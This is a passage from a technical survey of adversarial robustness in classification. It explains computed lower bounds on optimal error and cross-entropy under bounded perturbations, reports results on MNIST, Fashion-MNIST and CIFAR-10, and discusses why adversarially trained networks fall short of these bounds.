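Suppose the likelier label changes on a short stretch of the line and then changes back. A predictor that follows the change is right on the stretch but creates vulnerable inputs around it, which adds about r to its error. Ignoring the change avoids those boundaries but adds about h^(β+1) in clean errors, where h is the length of the stretch. The two amounts are equal when h is r^(1/(β+1)), which is 0.1 for r = 0.01 and β = 1. A robust predictor should therefore ignore changes on stretches shorter than this, even when they are much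 longer than the adversary's reach.

A learner that ignores these details can't always achieve the best rate both under attack and on clean inputs. In the one-dimensional example, when the adversary's reach is |S|^(−1/2), the best guaranteed excess under attack is proportional to |S|^(−3/8), but a learner that also achieves the best rate on clean inputs can guarantee only |S|^(−1/3). The ratio of the second to the first grows as |S|^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 with a million examples, ignoring constants.

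The best amount of smoothing depends on β, which a developer doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues choose the amount by fitting many classifiers to one part of the sample and testing them under attack on the rest. They tried this on 569 breast tumours, using three measurements of cell nuclei to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. Their method's test error, averaged over 17 attack sizes, was 6.4%. Neural networks trained on altered inputs in two different ways had errors of 6.8% and 7.0%, and two nearest-neighbour methods had errors of 8.9% and 9.6%. These figures don't show how far the best method is from the optimal error.

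## Measured optimal errors and the classifiers that fall short of them

Nobody knows the distribution that photographs come from, so researchers calculate the optimal error for a collection of them. They treat every picture in the collection as equally likely and all others as impossible. This gives a finite game with an exact value, and they can test a trained network on the same pictures.

Most of these calculations limit the Euclidean size of the alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. With a limit of 3, the adversary can turn nine pixels of an MNIST digit from black to white or shift all 784 by about 0.11. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an alteration of the same size spread evenly over them shifts each by about 0.05.

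### Two classes

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues calculated optimal errors for the classes numbered 3 and 7 in three datasets. These are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. For comparison, they used adversarial training, in which each step first alters the pictures to raise the network's loss and then adjusts the network to the altered versions. Ordinary networks in the study classified 99.9% of unaltered pictures correctly on the first two datasets and 97% on CIFAR-10.

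Under attack, the networks' errors were above the optimum, and the gap grew with the adversary's reach. Training stopped converging beyond a reach of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. It failed at the smallest reach on CIFAR-10, even though the adversary needs a much larger reach there than on the other two datasets before the optimal error rises to 50%.

If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the optimal error is almost always zero for limits below 0.5. It jumps to 50% at 0.5 because an adversary who can change every pixel by half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10 the optimal error was zero up to a limit of about 0.2, while the defences of the time had shown robustness only up to 0.1.

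### Three and ten classes

Dai and colleagues extended the comparison to three classes in 2023, with 1,000 pictures of each. On CIFAR-10 they used aeroplanes, birds and ships, and trained a large network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean pictures against stability under attack. The network's error stayed at about 60% or more even at a reach where the optimal error was close to zero, compared with 67% for always naming the same class.

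They also looked up the best certified classifiers for all ten classes on a public leaderboard. A certified classifier comes with proofs that no permitted alteration of a given picture changes its answer, and a picture without such a proof counts as an error.

| Dataset | Reach | Optimal error | Error of the best certified classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 44% |
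| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 80% |

The zero for MNIST at a reach of 2.0 must be a rounded figure, because Dai and colleagues' own calculation for the digits 1, 4 and 7 gives 0.45% at that reach. The last column may also slightly overstate the classifiers' errors. Certified errors are upper limits on the worst-case error, because a missing proof doesn't mean that a harmful alteration exists. Errors measured by attacking a network are lower limits, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. The results date from 2023 or earlier, and later networks may do better.

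Conflicts between pictures occur mostly in a few pairs of classes. On MNIST at a reach of 3, the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 had much higher optimal errors than any others. On CIFAR-10 at a reach of 4, the bird–deer pair had the highest optimal error.

Computing time limits the size of the groups of conflicting pictures that researchers can consider. For CIFAR-10 at a reach of 4, Dai and colleagues needed about three minutes with only pairwise conflicts and almost three hours with groups of three. With groups of four, the calculation hadn't finished after a day. Leaving out the larger groups gives only a lower limit on the optimal error, so they also calculated an upper one. They put the pictures in random order and kept each one that came before all the pictures it conflicts with. No two of the kept pictures conflict, so some deterministic predictor can protect them all. The two limits are close up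 to a reach of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, where the upper one rises sharply.

García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, developed faster methods for the same problem. They form each group of k pictures by joining two groups of k − 1 that differ in one member, then check whether the adversary can bring all k to one point. If the adversary's reach is small, few groups pass this check. They then solve the linear program over the groups that pass. Alternatively, they add a small reward for spreading weight widely and solve this approximate problem by repeated rescaling (the Sinkhorn algorithm).

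They also proved a limit on how much leaving out large groups can lower the computed error. Suppose the best attack gives a group of three a weight of w. Its three pairs, each with weight w/2, cover the same inputs equally well, but their total weight is 1.5w. Leaving out the group therefore lowers the computed error by at most w/2. In the triangle of red, green and blue inputs, w is 1/3, and the computed error falls by the maximum of 1/6, from 2/3 to 1/2. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 pictures from each of the ten classes, groups of three made almost no difference as long as the optimal error was below 0.3.

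### Cross-entropy and other losses

Adversarial training normally minimises cross-entropy, so a network might have a high error only because it was trained to minimise something other than error. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, tested this by calculating the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor can guarantee when there are two classes.

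Their algorithm first guesses that every input in a class should get its correct label with the same probability, equal to that class's share of the data. A flow calculation then either confirms the guess or splits the inputs into two parts, and the algorithm repeats the process on each part. In the original six-message game, c and f have no conflicts, so both get probability 1. The other four messages fall into two parts:

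| Part | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|
| a and d | 0.80 for a, 0.20 for d |
| b and e | 0.25 for b, 0.75 for e |

Within each part, each of the two messages gets a probability equal to its share of their total. For example, a has probability 0.40 and d has 0.10, so a gets 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 and d gets 0.20. The remaining conflict, between b and d, causes no difficulty because their assigned probabilities, 0.25 and 0.20, add up to less than 1. The lowest guaranteed cross-entropy is about 0.363, compared with 0.611 for a filter that ignores the message and reports the base rates. If the filter gives only the likelier label, it protects a and e and gives up b and d, which form the minimum vertex cover. Bhagoji and colleagues recover the optimal error from the optimal probabilities in this way, breaking ties at 1/2 consistently.

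They applied the algorithm to classes 3 and 7 again, with 5,000 pictures of each. The table shows the cross-entropy on the Fashion-MNIST training pictures. A predictor that always gives each label probability 1/2 has a cross-entropy of 0.693.

| Reach | Optimal loss | Adversarially trained network | Network trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.305 | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| 5.0 | 0.401 | 0.451 | 0.419 |

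The soft labels are the optimal predictor's probabilities, with a minimum probability for the correct label. Training on them closed roughly half the gap or more.

These gaps are small enough that the weakness of the attack matters. At a reach of 5.0, a larger network had a measured loss of 0.387, below the optimum of 0.401. No predictor can have a worst-case loss below the optimum on the same pictures, so the attack probably missed the most harmful alterations.

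In 2025, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extended the calculation to any number of labels and any loss that is convex in the predicted probabilities. For a finite collection of inputs, finding the optimum is a convex problem with one unknown for each clean input and one constraint for each group of inputs with different labels. Leaving out the constraints for large groups still gives a valid lower bound on the optimal loss. The theory also covers an adversary who is penalized more for larger alterations instead of facing a fixed limit.

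For cross-entropy and fixed corruption sets, the optimal predictor takes the largest q for each label at z, as the predictor that minimises errors does, but then scales these numbers to add up to 1. For the garbled message "bd", the numbers are 0.25 for harmless and 0.20 for spam, so the filter gives "harmless" a probability of 0.56.

The optimal error is a lower bound on the optimal cross-entropy, since −ln v is never less than 1 − v, but the bound can be loose. In the six-message game, the bound is 0.15, while the optimal cross-entropy is 0.363.

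### Why an optimum of zero is easy to reach

The optimal error of a collection is zero if no two pictures with different labels are within twice the adversary's reach of each other. A nearest-neighbour rule gives each received picture the label of the closest picture in the collection. It makes no errors in this case, because an altered picture is within the adversary's reach of its original and farther than that from every picture with a different label.

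Dai and colleagues measured, for each class, the average distance from a picture to the nearest one in another class. In CIFAR-10 the averages range from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, so a typical picture has no conflicts until the adversary's reach exceeds 4 or 5. In MNIST they range from 4.3 to 7.1, so conflicts become common at a reach of between 2 and 4.

A rule that looks up the nearest stored picture may do badly on new ones. An optimal error of zero therefore means only that the adversary can't make any two differently labelled pictures in the collection identical. It doesn't mean that a network trained on the collection will resist attacks on other pictures, or that any predictor could.

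### From a sample to the whole distribution

The optimal error computed on a random sample is, on average, lower than the true optimum. A fixed predictor's error on a random sample equals its true error on average, but the optimal predictor for a sample can fit that sample's peculiarities. The average of the sample optima therefore can't exceed the true optimum, and by the same reasoning it can't fall as the sample grows.

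Dai and colleagues' figures for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 fit this pattern.

| Reach | 1,000 training pictures per class | All training pictures (about 6,000 per class) | 1,000 test pictures per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 3.0 | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 25.9% | 21.8% |

The two small samples give similar results, but the full training set gives a higher figure at every reach.

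If there are finitely many possible inputs, the shortfall disappears as the sample grows. When the optimal q is unique, the sample optimum is approximately normally distributed around the true one, by a central limit theorem. With two labels, its standard deviation is √(L*(1 − L*)/n) for a sample of n inputs. In the six-message game, samples of 1,000 messages would give an optimum of about 15%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

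If several values of q are optimal, the distribution of the sample optimum can be lopsided. Suppose two labels are equally common and the adversary can blank everything. The true optimal error is 50%, but the sample optimum is the share of the sample's rarer label, which cannot exceed 50%. With 100 inputs, it averages 46%.

Photographs are a much harder case because a sample contains almost none of the possible ones. Even with no adversary, two overlapping bell curves with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1 give every predictor an error of at least 15.9%. Yet no two points in a sample coincide, so the sample's optimal error is zero. In one dimension, the overlap is detectable with a large sample and a small reach, but in many dimensions the sampled points remain far apart. In the 2021 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues compared exact and sampled cross-entropy for Gaussian data. The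 gap was small in two dimensions and large in 100.

In an extreme case, the sampled value can be far too low. Suppose each picture conflicts with exactly one in a billion of the pictures in the other class, and the two classes are equally common. The adversary can spread each picture's probability evenly over its conflicts, so the true optimal error is 50%. A sample of 5,000 pictures per class has 25 million cross-class pairs, so it contains 0.025 conflicts on average. At least 97.5% of such samples would have no conflicts, and therefore an optimal error of zero.

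Repeating the calculation on fresh samples wouldn't reveal the mistake. Replacing one picture in a sample of n changes the sample's optimal error by at most 1/n, so different samples of the same size give similar results. With 3,000 pictures, the result is within 2.5 percentage points of the average for samples of that size at least 95% of the time, but that average may be far below the true value. Nothing suggests that real photographs are as extreme as the example, but an optimal error of zero on a few thousand photographs doesn't rule out that they are.

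Another problem is that the optimal error can jump suddenly. In the three-class example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, suppose the third class moves towards the point where all three corruption sets would meet, halving its remaining distance at each step. The optimal error is 1/3 at every step but 2/3 in the limit, so approximating the limiting data in this way gives the wrong answer however close the approximation is.

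Giving the adversary a slightly larger reach corrects this. If each input in the approximation is within δ of the true one, an adversary with a reach of r + δ can do everything to the approximate data that an adversary with a reach of r can do to the true data. The optimal error on the approximate data at r + δ is therefore an upper limit on the true optimal error at r. In the example, this limit is 2/3. The limit is of little use for photographs if a new picture is usually far from every picture in the sample, because δ then has to be large.

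### Why trained networks fall short

The calculated optimal error is exact on the training pictures, so an underestimate can't explain the gaps there. Either the network can't represent a good enough predictor or training fails to find one.

Some failures are clearly failures of optimisation. In the 2021 experiments on MNIST at a reach of 3, a network with the standard activation function (the function that each unit applies to its input) had a training loss of 0.106. The same network had a loss of 1.06 with ELU as its activation function and 13.0 with tanh. The ELU and tanh networks both did worse than they would have with the weights of their last layer set to zero, which gives both labels probability 1/2 and a loss of 0.693 under any attack.

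It is less clear whether networks are also too small. Dai and colleagues compared three sizes on CIFAR-10 and found that the larger networks did better at a reach of 1 but not at larger reaches, where trained networks often did no better than guessing. This again suggests that optimisation is the problem, although a much larger network might still have helped.

The choice of loss explains part of the gap, but not all of it. Bhagoji and colleagues found that networks also fell short of the optimal cross-entropy, though they came much closer to it than to the optimal error. This may be because small changes in a predicted probability near 1/2 hardly affect cross-entropy but can double the error. Suppose two equally likely pictures conflict, and a network's probability for the first label varies between 0.49 and 0.51 across the altered versions of each. The adversary can raise the cross-entropy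 only from 0.693 to 0.713, but it can make the network wrong about both pictures instead of one.

At a reach of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training brought the training loss down to zero, but the test loss was about 1, and the network classified only slightly more than half of the test pictures correctly under attack. The zero training loss rules out the network's size and the optimisation as causes. Either the network had too few examples to learn from, or the true optimal error is well above zero, and these measurements can't distinguish the two. On Fashion-MNIST at a reach of 5.0, by contrast, the training and test losses were both 0.451, so a shortage of examples can't be the main cause of the loss there.

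### Altered pictures that people misread

The calculations also don't account for how a person would read an altered picture. An adversary may be able to close the top of a handwritten 4 by changing a few pixels, so that people read it as a 9. If no 9 in the collection is close enough to the altered picture, this change doesn't raise the optimal error, because a predictor that knows the collection can still trace the picture back to the 4.

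The correct label is the clean input's label, so a person who answers "9" is wrong. A network whose error is above the calculated optimum may therefore be failing partly on pictures that people would also misread. Finding out how often this happens requires people to label the attacked pictures without seeing the originals, because the optimal error doesn't measure it.
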